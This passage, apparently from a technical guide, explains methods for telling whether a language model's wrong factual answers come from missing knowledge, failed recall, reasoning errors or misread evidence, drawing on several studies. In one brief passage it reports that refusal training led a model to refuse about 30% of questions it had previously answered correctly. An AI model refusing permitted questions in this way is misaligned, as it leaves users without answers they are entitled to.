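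Much of the difference could come from the rules for success. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt, whatever the wording. It has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts, so the question would count as a semantic illusion. Its chance of being right at least five times in eight attempts is only 0.3%, so the same question would almost certainly fail in WikiProfile. The label "semantic illusion" therefore doesn't show that wording affected the answer.

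The statistical tests also compare success rates over all the facts for two wordings. If the natural wording helps with some facts and hurts with about as many others, the overall rates barely change. Kim and colleagues instead look at one question at a time and try many more wordings.

One correct answer is enough for an investigator who wants to know whether the model could have produced the answer without outside help. A developer who wants to know whether users can rely on the model without a search needs it to answer every question correctly, because a model can easily get a fact right on one question and wrong on another.

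The two tests also differ in how they handle the direction of a question. The re-asking test has to leave out "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" because it contains the answer to the Boardwalk question. If the model can answer only this direct form, it may fail on every equivalent wording of the Boardwalk question, and the test will report a confabulation even though the model has stored the fact.

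This problem is common in WikiProfile, where only the reverse questions failed for 40% to 50% of the facts the larger models didn't know. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 could recall 83% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could often recognise the answer they had failed to produce. If re-asking fails, an investigator should therefore ask the question in the other direction and record that result separately.

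### Let the model reason before it answers

Letting the model write out intermediate text often recovers facts it can't recall directly. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The gains were larger where recall had been weaker. For example, thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

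Sampling more answers doesn't seem to substitute for letting the model reason. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the share of questions with at least one right answer was higher for every model on both question sets, and in some cases it nearly doubled. The models could therefore recall some facts after reasoning that they effectively couldn't recall in 100 direct attempts. This makes a confabulation label provisional if the test was run without reasoning.

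Reasoning can help a model answer a simple factual question even when no chain of deductions is needed. Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for two explanations. One is that the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one question set was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The gain shrank when the filler was very long.

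The other explanation is that related facts help the model recall the answer. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning and removed any statement that linked the answer to the question. Giving the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning off recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. However, reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

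A right answer after reasoning may also come from inference rather than recall of the fact itself. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that hasn't stored where Oasis first played. It could recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there for new bands, and correctly infer that Oasis probably first played there.

Another possibility is that reasoning only makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. Calderon and colleagues tested this by checking whether reasoning also increased the number of questions that a model answered correctly most of the time. It did for most of the models trained to reason. For the Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, it produced more occasional successes but fewer consistent ones. For such models, a single correct answer after reasoning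 is weak evidence of stored knowledge.

Even models trained to reason may not make full use of their stored knowledge by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction to think step by step helps them recall facts, although they don't need it for mathematics or programming. An investigator should run the re-asking test first without reasoning, where the model allows it, and then with reasoning and this instruction. Recording the two results separately shows whether the model needed the reasoning text to recall the answer.

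### Do not count hints as re-asking

A hint can bring out a fact that no fair wording of the question does, but it also supplies part of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They based their main results on answers of at least two tokens, because the hint would give away a one-token answer completely. Depending on the model, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions.

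Some of that improvement must come from the information in the token. The researchers therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that fitted the same type of answer and the model had rated equally likely. Models continued the correct ones with more confidence, which suggests that they recognised them. Models could also use their own reasoning to solve most of the errors that the hint corrected.

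These results suggest that many errors begin with a wrong first token rather than with a missing fact. The hint corrected about two thirds of the errors where the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third where it had ranked below the top thousand. If the model answers correctly only when given a hint or the original Wikipedia passage, it probably has the fact stored, but the question should keep its original label in the re-asking test.

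### Lucky guesses

The more often an investigator asks, the more chances a model has to be right by luck. If each guess has a probability *p* of being correct and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses this formula for repeated attempts at programming problems. It also applies to a model that doesn't know which band played at the Boardwalk and picks at random from 25 plausible ones, which makes *p* 0.04. The table shows how often such guesses would pass four possible rules. For comparison, the last row shows a fact that the model does know but recalls on only 15% of attempts.

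| | At least 1 right in 10 | At least 1 right in 30 | At least 3 right in 30 | At least 5 right in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a birthday | 3% | 8% | under 0.01% | almost 0% |
| Guessing among 25 bands | 34% | 71% | 12% | under 0.001% |
| Guessing among 4 options | 94% | over 99.9% | 99% | 3% |
| Guessing yes or no | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 36% |
| Recalling a fact on 15% of attempts | 80% | 99% | 85% | 0.3% |

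Suppose a model gets 200 questions wrong. For 100 of them it guesses among 25 answers, and for the other 100 it can recall the fact on 15% of attempts. If each question is asked ten times and at least one correct answer counts as knowledge, the test identifies about 80 of the recallable facts but mislabels 34 that the model lacks as known. With 30 attempts and the same threshold, it identifies 99 of the recallable facts but mislabels 71 others, so about 42% of its "knows it" labels are false. Requiring at least three correct answers in 30 attempts lowers that share to 12% and still identifies 85 of the recallable facts.

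The table also shows why yes/no questions are poorly suited to this test. ChatGPT's correct answer to a reworded question about the prime number 3691 is weak evidence by itself that it had the knowledge, because a model that was guessing would also get some wordings right. An open question, such as one asking for the factors of a number, is harder to answer correctly by guessing.

A model's guesses are less independent than the formula assumes. If a model answers "politician" whenever it doesn't know someone's occupation, it will be wrong every time for a musician and right every time for a politician. Repeating a direct question doesn't expose the lucky guesses, even under WikiProfile's rule of five right answers in eight. WikiProfile's reverse questions can expose them, because the default answer "politician" doesn't help a model name a particular person.

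Some evidence suggests that such shortcuts can account for much of what a model appears to know. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) re-examined 1,209 facts that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL. The paper classified 510 of the correct answers as likely results of shortcuts and only 478 as likely exact recall. GPT-2 XL is an early model, much weaker than current ones, so the proportions for current models may be very different.

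The wrong answers can help distinguish recall from luck. *LUMOS* points out that pass@k doesn't take them into account, because it counts only whether a right answer appears. If Oasis comes up four times in 30 answers and no other band comes up more than once, the model probably has some information that favours Oasis. If three other Manchester bands come up just as often, the answers look like guesses from a list.

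An investigator can also ask again with the wording that succeeded. If the model then names Oasis in at least five of eight new attempts, random guessing among 25 bands is a very unlikely explanation. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recalls the fact on only 15% of attempts would also nearly always fail this check.

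## Look for the fact inside the model and in its training data

Asking a question again tests what a model can produce. Investigators with access to the model's weights can also examine the computation behind a wrong answer, and those with the training text can search it for the fact. Most users of commercial models can do neither, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

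The table compares four methods. *Hidden states* are the numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers.

| Method | What it reads | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the subject | How much the output changes when noise obscures the subject's name | Whether the answer depends on that subject |
| Steering | Whether an answer improves when the hidden states move towards those of correct answers | That the right answer was within reach, if steering works |
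| Probing | Patterns in the hidden states, using a small trained classifier | Whether the model's state resembles the states behind correct, or consistent, answers |
| Corpus search | The training text | Whether the fact, or a competing falsehood, was there to learn |

### Disturb the subject: the Model Knowledge Test

Lee, Hsu and Chen (2024), in *LLM Hallucination Reasoning with Zero-shot Knowledge Test*, made an early attempt to separate knowledge gaps from slips without an outside source. They call a text *fabricated* if the model lacks the knowledge to write it. If the model has the knowledge, the text is *aligned* when it agrees with that knowledge and *misaligned* when it doesn't. Misaligned text roughly corresponds to slips.

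Suppose a model knows that the pika, a small mammal, lives in rocky areas. If noise obscures the word "pika", the model should find "rocky" much less likely. For an invented animal called a "Snakadsau", the model can only write something generally plausible, so obscuring the name should change little. The Model Knowledge Test measures this change:

1. Run the prompt and the answer through the model, and find the noun phrase in the prompt that receives the most *attention*, the weighting by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. This phrase is the subject.
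2. Add random noise to the subject's *embedding*, the numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input.
3. Compare the next-token probabilities with and without noise at every noun, number, verb and adjective in the answer.
4. Repeat with ten different draws of noise and average the results.
5. Label the text fabricated if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, send it to the consistency check SelfCheckGPT, which labels it aligned or misaligned.

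For one draw of noise, the score is

score = (1/|*T*|) Σ KL(*Pᵢ* ‖ *P̂ᵢ*), summed over the tokens *i* in *T*

where *T* is the set of tokens compared in step 3, and *Pᵢ* and *P̂ᵢ* are the model's probabilities at token *i* before and after adding the noise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

KL(*P* ‖ *P̂*) = Σ *P*(*w*) ln [*P*(*w*) / *P̂*(*w*)], summed over all possible tokens *w*.

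If noise lowers the probability of "rocky" from 0.8 to 0.3 and leaves the proportions among the other words unchanged, the divergence at that token is 0.53. If the probability falls only to 0.75, the divergence is 0.007.

Lee and colleagues scale the noise by the model's familiarity with the subject because they want the noise to have little effect on unfamiliar names. But their printed formula gives improbable names higher familiarity scores and therefore more noise, so anyone reproducing the test should check this step.

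The test of the method used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. Each table cell gives the result for NEC, a set of questions on topics such as sports and animals, then the result for a set of biographies.

| Actual type | Labelled aligned | Labelled misaligned | Labelled fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 92% / 85% | 1% / 0% | 7% / 15% |
| Misaligned | 17% / 1% | 75% / 81% | 8% / 18% |
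| Fabricated | 22% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 77% / 99% |

SelfCheckGPT alone caught only 6% of the fabricated text in NEC, compared with 78% when the Model Knowledge Test came first. On the biographies, the figures were 68% and 99%. The NEC result fits the earlier evidence that models can repeat an invented answer.

The method needs labelled examples, although its name includes "zero-shot". Lee and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the thresholds, which were 0.023 for NEC and 0.198 for the biographies. A threshold chosen for one kind of text could therefore fail badly on another.

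A high score shows that the answer depends on the subject, but not that the model has stored the fact. A model may have stored many facts about Oasis but not where the band first played. If it uses those facts to name a plausible Manchester club, the answer could still score high.

### HACK: label errors by behaviour, then test the labels with steering

Simhi and colleagues take a different approach in HACK. They label errors from the model's answers and then use its internals to test whether the labels mean anything. The labels come from three steps:

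1. Ask each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with some randomness. Include three solved examples in the prompt.
2. Count the fact as known if all six answers match the reference exactly, and as unknown if none do. Leave out the questions in between, which made up only 3% to 5% of the total.
3. Ask the known questions again under different prompts. Some only demand accuracy, while others give the model a persona or describe a student who just needs to pass a test. A wrong answer at this step counts as an error despite knowledge.

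For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. In step 3, the models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt.

The "unknown" label is much weaker than the fairly strict "known" label, because all six attempts use the same wording and the model cannot reason before answering. A model that recalls a fact on 15% of independent attempts will miss it on all six 38% of the time. The facts labelled "unknown" therefore probably include many that the model has stored but seldom recalls.

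To test the labels, Simhi and colleagues steered the model towards correct answers. They averaged the model's internal activations over wrong answers of one type (*H*) and over correct answers (*F*), and then changed the activations *E* for a new question to

*E′* = *E* + *α*(*F* − *H*)

where *α* sets the strength of the push. They made this change in 48 of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens.

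Steering worked better where the model had the knowledge, but it left most errors of both types uncorrected. On the trivia questions, it corrected an average of 17% of the errors the model made despite having the knowledge and 6% of those labelled as due to missing knowledge. At those rates, a successful correction nearly triples the odds that the model had the knowledge, but a failed one lowers them by only about 12%, so it is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

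This test is also somewhat circular, as the re-asking labels were. All the errors despite knowledge appeared after a change of prompt, so many of them may be easy to reverse by any means. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that errors they induced this way may differ from those in ordinary use.

### Errors that are certain despite knowledge

HACK also sorts errors by certainty. It measures this with the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, or semantic entropy. For each measure, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold *t* that minimised

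(wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*)

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Crossing certainty with knowledge gives four types of error. An error despite knowledge is *certainty misalignment* if the model is certain and *hesitation* if it isn't. An error without knowledge is an *uninformed guess* if the model is certain and *informed hedging* if it isn't. The name "uninformed guess" can mislead, because this type includes learned falsehoods as well as confident inventions. HACK has no test to separate them.

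The percentages in the paper refer to different groups:

| Reported figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 4% to 14% wrong despite knowledge | Questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six |
| Up to 22% corrected by steering | Errors despite knowledge, in the test portion of the data |
| Under 8% corrected by steering | Errors labelled as lacking knowledge, in the test portion of the data |
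| 9% to 43% certain | Errors despite knowledge |

The last figure is a share of the models' errors on questions they knew, not of all the questions they knew. With realistic prompts, the models got about 4% to 11% of known questions wrong. If they were certain in 9% to 43% of those errors, they would have been both certain and wrong on very roughly 0.3% to 5% of known questions.

These errors are uncommon, but they don't look random. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors under two different prompts, measuring certainty by token probability. On one dataset, the two sets overlapped by 26% to 41% (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either). Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 5% to 14%.

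By contrast, on questions where two different models both had the relevant knowledge, their errors overlapped by just 9% to 16%. An investigator therefore can't apply one model's label to another.

Errors that a model makes with high certainty, despite knowing the right answer, are a particular problem for the self-evaluation signals. Methods that withheld low-certainty answers did well on errors in general but much worse on these. A *linear probe*, which classifies hidden states using a weighted sum of their numbers, performed more evenly.

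### Probe for knowledge that the model doesn't express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a linear probe to ask whether models store more than they express. Their definition of knowledge depends on ranking. Given a method that scores possible answers to a question,

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

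Under that scoring method, a model has perfect knowledge of the fact if *K* is 1. The formal definition averages *K* over all wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording because the procedure already required a lot of computation.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer got three pairs correct, so *K* was 3/8. P(True) got five correct, and the probe got all eight.

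The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it hadn't appeared, and had another model label every candidate as right or wrong. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so the probe learned to tell right answers from wrong ones in cases where the model probably had the information.

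The probe gave a higher average *K* than any score based on output probabilities, for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative increases in *K* (from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%), not the share of its knowledge that a model hides. P(True) came closest to the probe in every comparison.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in eight of these cases (7.2% of all questions, on average), the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. If the probe is right about these questions, even re-asking a question many times can make a fact look missing when the model has stored it.

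The method has practical limits. The investigator has to supply the right answer, so a high *K* shows that the model's states rank it above the alternatives, not that the model could have recalled it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The three models tested each had 7 to 9 billion weights.

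### Decodable does not mean known

How much a model appears to know depends on the test. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, point out that reasonable tests of recognition give different results for which facts are available to a model. They therefore avoid the word "knowledge" and ask only whether the first token of the right answer can be read from the hidden states before the model answers.

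The researchers tried to read the fact from inside the model in three ways. The first applies the model's output step to its middle layers, the second adds a fitted correction for each layer, and the third uses a trained probe. A fact counted as readable only if the right token scored higher than answers to similar questions. The researchers also trained a control probe with randomly chosen "right" answers, because a flexible probe can find patterns unrelated to the fact.

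In a substantial share of failures, the right token was readable but the model chose another. Whether the model chooses it depends on the margin

*M* = *z*(right token) − *z*(strongest competitor)

where *z* is the score that the model gives a token just before turning scores into probabilities. A positive margin means that the right token beats every other candidate word.

When Ruscio and Thompson raised the final state's support for the right token to a level typical of successful answers, that token ranked first in most failures for most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. A fact can thus be decodable without being recoverable, and recovering its first token doesn't guarantee the complete answer. One successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model could have answered.

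An earlier version of the paper processed the final hidden states incorrectly, and the resulting scores matched the model's own top choice only 16% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. After the correction, they matched 96% to 100% of the time. An investigator should check for this match before interpreting any reading of the hidden states.

### Predict consistency from the hidden states

*Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that predicts whether a model would repeat its answer. The paper's system, BAFH, combines this classifier with a retrieval check based on FActScore. BAFH labels a wrong answer an *overconfident hallucination* if the classifier predicts a confident state and an *unaware hallucination* if it predicts an uncertain one.

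To create training labels, the researchers collected ten answers to each question. They labelled the model's state confident if all ten agreed and uncertain if the most common answer appeared fewer than five times. They then trained the classifier, a small neural network, to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of a single answer. Once trained, the classifier needs only one answer to each question instead of ten.

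Across two question sets and eight models, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.91. It assigned 68% to 82% of wrong answers to the right type, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator would probably get worse results in practice, because the researchers left out questions whose most common answer appeared five to nine times. In a separate test, the classifier did better when the two cut-offs were further apart.

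The classifier is a consistency check that takes less compute, and like other consistency checks, it misses errors that the model repeats. It also depends on the model, the subject and the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues trained a new one for each combination.

A second experiment in the paper gives better evidence about causes. The researchers showed each of four models its own wrong answer next to the right one and asked it to choose. In the confident state, the models chose the wrong answer 73% to 86% of the time. In the uncertain state, they did 47% to 51% of the time, which is about what guessing would produce.

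We would expect the result for uncertain errors if the models mostly lacked the fact. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confident errors come from false information or misleading associations in the training text. That would explain the strong preference, but so could a tendency to favour familiar-looking answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that the hidden states for confident errors overlapped with those for correct answers, which raises the question of what probes detect.

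### Why a wrong association can look like recall

Researchers disagree about whether hidden states can separate true answers from false ones. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple directions in a model's hidden states distinguish whether it is about to recall a fact correctly or incorrectly, even when the context changes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the signal mostly reflects whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, regardless of whether the answer is true.

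For example, a model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association, because his name often appears with that city. Both answers are false, but only the second comes from something the model learned about the subject.

Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it was smaller. Of 8,787 errors by Llama-3-8B, 16% were associated.

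They then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. Using the probability of the answer's tokens instead gave an AUROC of 0.49 for associated errors. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also about 30% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

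Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues selected them. They labelled an error as associated if it depended on the subject as strongly as the average correct answer, so other signs of subject use should look similar too. They acknowledge this for the attention results. They also found the same resemblance when they disturbed parts of the computation that they hadn't used for labelling. The study covers two small models and short factual prompts, so its findings may not apply to longer answers or to models that reason before answering.

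This result also limits what the Model Knowledge Test can establish, because both methods disturb the subject and treat a large change in the output as a sign that the model is using its knowledge of that subject. Associated errors should therefore tend to pass the test, and the consistency check will then miss any that the model repeats. These errors also make up a larger share of mistakes on popular subjects. For the most popular subjects in the study, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, compared with 1% and 94% for the least popular.

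The findings of Gekhman and colleagues in *Inside-Out* don't necessarily conflict with this. Cheang and colleagues tried to tell whether a single hidden state belonged to a true or a false answer, across many questions. Gekhman and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which removes differences in how familiar the subjects are. A probe may be able to rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace even if it can't recognise "Chicago" as false when given that answer alone. HACK also found that probes trained on errors the model made despite knowing the answer worked almost as well on types of prompt they weren't trained on, so the hidden states do contain some information about such errors.

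Weak dependence on the subject is reasonable evidence that the model guessed. Strong dependence is harder to interpret, because it can occur with a correct answer, a learned falsehood or a misused association. A probe can't replace the retrieval check, and Chauhan's probe did poorly on questions that have no answer.

### Search the training text

If the training text is available, an investigator can check whether the model had a chance to learn the fact. In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues searched large public collections of training text and sorted false claims into three types:

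| Type | What the training text contains | Causes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | Failure to store the fact, inaccessible knowledge, slip |
| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact that the model takes out of context | Learned falsehood, misused association |
| C | Neither the correct nor an incorrect fact | Missing knowledge, with the model generalising too far |

The column of causes is an interpretation, because the types describe only the text. The types can also overlap as worded, since a large collection may contain both the right fact and a wrong one. Recording one of four results is safer: only the right fact, only a wrong one, both, or neither. If both appear, the investigator can count how often each does.

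A model may not have learned a fact that appears in its training text. The fact may appear only once or in an unusual form, and training doesn't store every sentence. Gemma 3 12B, for example, failed WikiProfile's storage test on many facts that were probably in its training text. A type A error could therefore be a knowledge gap, and the remedy might be retrieval rather than rewording the question.

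Finding a false claim in the training data doesn't prove that the model copied it. For example, a model could have invented the nonexistent software packages in HALoGEN without learning their names from the pages where they appear, because package names follow predictable patterns. Copying is more likely if the false claim is specific and appears often in the data, and if the model repeats it when the prompt is worded in several ways.

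The search itself can also give the wrong result. A page may mention Oasis and the Boardwalk without connecting them, so finding both names doesn't show that the page states the fact. Searching for one exact sentence misses pages that state the fact in other words. If a developer hasn't published its training text, a public collection is only a substitute. The developer may have trained the model on pages that the collection lacks, or filtered out pages that it includes.

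For the Boardwalk error, an investigator would therefore look for passages that connect either band with a first gig at the club, in several wordings and with the band and club in either order. If a hundred pages named Oasis and none named the Stone Roses, a lack of training text would probably not explain the error, but the model could still have failed to store or recall the fact. If several pages named the Stone Roses, the most direct way to test the influence of those pages would be to retrain the model without them, which would be far too expensive for most investigators.

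## Identify failures of reasoning, of reading evidence and of honest reporting

A model can have every fact it needs and still give an unsupported answer. It may combine the facts wrongly, overlook a passage in the prompt, or report something other than what it worked out. Searching the weights or the training text doesn't reveal these failures, so an investigator has to change the model's input and see how the answer changes.

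### Supply the missing fact and ask again

The investigator supplies the fact that the model seems to lack and asks the question again in a new session. If the answer becomes right, the cause was probably missing knowledge. If it stays wrong, faulty reasoning or poor use of evidence is more likely. This test can't distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it failed to recall, because supplying the fact fixes both.

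The test works only if the supplied fact isn't itself the answer. If the prompt says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model that names Oasis has shown only that it can find the name in the prompt. A better question is who sang for the band that played its first gig there, because the model still has to recall Liam Gallagher's name.

An answer can also become right for reasons unrelated to the fact. The original error may have been a slip that any second attempt would correct, or the longer prompt may have changed the answer. To check for these, the investigator should ask the question again with nothing added, and once more with unrelated text of the same length. If 20 of 100 wrong answers become right in these control runs and 50 become right with the fact, only about 30 of the corrections are due to the fact.

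Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FinEval-KR*, ran a small experiment on 200 finance problems that each needed one formula, using unrelated text as a control. GPT-4o solved 64.5% of the problems without help, 80.5% when the prompt listed the variables and their values, and 92.5% when it also gave the formula. *FinEval-KR* treats both additions as knowledge, but the values came from the problem itself, so the first gain of 16 points mostly reflects help with reading. Only the further gain of 12 points from the formula clearly concerns knowledge.

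One of their sample problems shows how added information can reveal an assumption behind the reference answer as well as a fact. An investor buys a fund for 50,000 yuan at the start of 2022, it is worth 67,000 yuan on 7 April 2025, and the model has to calculate the annual growth rate. The added list of values gives the period as three years, which leads to the reference answer of about 10.2%. The actual period is nearly 3.3 years, which gives 9.4%. A model that counted the days correctly would get no credit until it was given the list and used three years instead.

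### FinEval-KR: diagnose an error in three stages

The full FinEval-KR test contains 9,782 finance problems in Chinese, most of which take several steps to solve. It has three stages:

1. The model solves the problem. If the answer is wrong, a judge model finds the first wrong step and lists the knowledge the model lacked.
2. The model receives that knowledge and tries again.
3. The judge compares the two attempts. It blames missing knowledge if the second attempt is right or goes wrong at a later step. It blames reasoning if the second attempt goes wrong at the same step.

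The published rule has no label for a second attempt that goes wrong at an earlier step.

Two scores summarise the results:

reasoning score = right answers ÷ (all questions − errors blamed on missing knowledge)

knowledge score = 1 − (distinct knowledge points involved in those errors ÷ all distinct knowledge points)

The split between missing knowledge and faulty reasoning can also be calculated from the published scores. GPT-4o answered 68.5% of the questions correctly and had a reasoning score of 0.807. Out of 1,000 questions, it therefore got about 685 right, about 150 wrong for lack of knowledge and about 165 wrong through faulty reasoning. By the same calculation, missing knowledge accounts for roughly 40% to 55% of errors across the 18 models.

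Dou and colleagues conclude that reasoning limits the leading models more than knowledge does, because the best models have similar knowledge scores and the reasoning score closely follows accuracy. But the knowledge score counts each missing piece of knowledge once, no matter how many errors it causes. The reasoning score also rises with accuracy partly because both have the number of right answers in the numerator. The split of errors between the two causes suggests that they matter about equally.

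Finance experts agreed with 93% of the judge's attributions, but with 20% when the researchers simply asked OpenAI's o1 model to find the cause. Agreement with experts doesn't establish that the supplied knowledge made the difference, though. The main test has no control attempt and the models ran with random sampling, so the test probably counts some slips as missing knowledge.

The judge's note can also reveal the mistake. In one example, a model used an annual interest rate to calculate a monthly payment, and the "missing knowledge" was that the calculation requires the monthly rate. The model may have known this and overlooked it. If the note led the model to correct its answer, the test would still classify the error as missing knowledge.

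### Ambiguous questions can look like missing knowledge

If a question has two reasonable readings, a model may give different answers because it switches between readings. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen succeeded him, so either name is defensible. A consistency check would indicate uncertainty even though the model has all the relevant facts.

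The researchers sampled ten answers per question and kept the questions with high entropy. A second model then read the answers and attributed the disagreement to ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. To test these labels, the researchers rewrote each question more clearly and measured how far the entropy fell:

| Questions and model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
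| AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as expected, but the differences are modest. Clarification reduced entropy for supposed knowledge gaps at least 65% as much as for ambiguous questions. Part of each reduction may be regression to the mean, because questions chosen for an unusually high score tend to score lower when measured again. The labels are useful hints, but clarifying the question is a better test.

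Nan and colleagues also had the second model name the missing knowledge, searched the web for a short explanation of it, and put that text before the question. On uncertain physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, but Llama3-8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. GPT-4o may have needed only the explanation, while the weaker model often couldn't apply it. As in the main FinEval-KR test, they compared the new answers with the original ones, not with answers given after an irrelevant passage.

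The researchers then examined 40 of the physics and chemistry questions by hand. In 23 cases the model was still wrong after it received the explanation, usually because of faulty logic or a mistake in a long calculation. For one question about acidity, the second model had identified the gap as missing knowledge of quantities in acid–base reactions. But the ten answers contained several different errors, including confusion between moles and concentration, arithmetic slips and misuse of a formula, and the single label for the question left out most of them.

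### PRISM: build questions that test one failure at a time

Instead of diagnosing an error afterwards, researchers can write questions that should fail for only one reason. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, divided 9,448 questions among four types of failure:

- **Knowledge error**: the model has stored wrong or outdated information.
- **Knowledge missing**: the model lacks the information. These questions cover invented entities, private information and recent news, among other subjects.
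- **Reasoning error**: the model has the necessary facts but combines them wrongly. Most of these questions include the facts in the prompt.
- **Instruction error**: the model breaks an explicit rule, for example about length or format.

They tested 24 models. The table gives the percentage of marks that five of them lost on each type:

| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning error | Instruction error |
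|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 19.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 24.7 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 28.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 23.4 |

Reasoning questions had the highest error rate for 23 of the 24 models, and missing-knowledge questions had the lowest for 23. These rates depend on how hard the researchers made each set, and the reasoning questions include competition mathematics, so the results don't mean that reasoning failures cause most unsupported answers in ordinary use.

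PRISM also labels questions rather than answers, so if a model misreads a question in the missing-knowledge set, the failure still counts as missing knowledge. The types overlap in places. Wu and colleagues define a knowledge error as a wrong fact in the model's memory, but in the cases they analyse in detail, the model also ignores correct evidence in the prompt, so these cases combine a learned falsehood with a failure to use evidence.

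PRISM's training experiment suggests that the distinction matters because a remedy for the wrong cause can do harm. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to maths problems, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95% to 89%, but its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67% and its rate of instruction errors from 35% to 62%. The experiment covered only one small model and one training set.

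### Check whether the documents were sufficient

When a model answers from documents, the investigator should first check whether the documents contained enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

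This check doesn't need the right answer, which makes it usable before anyone knows whether the model was correct. It also means that a context can be sufficient and false. Combining it with the model's response gives these possibilities:

| | Wrong answer | No answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
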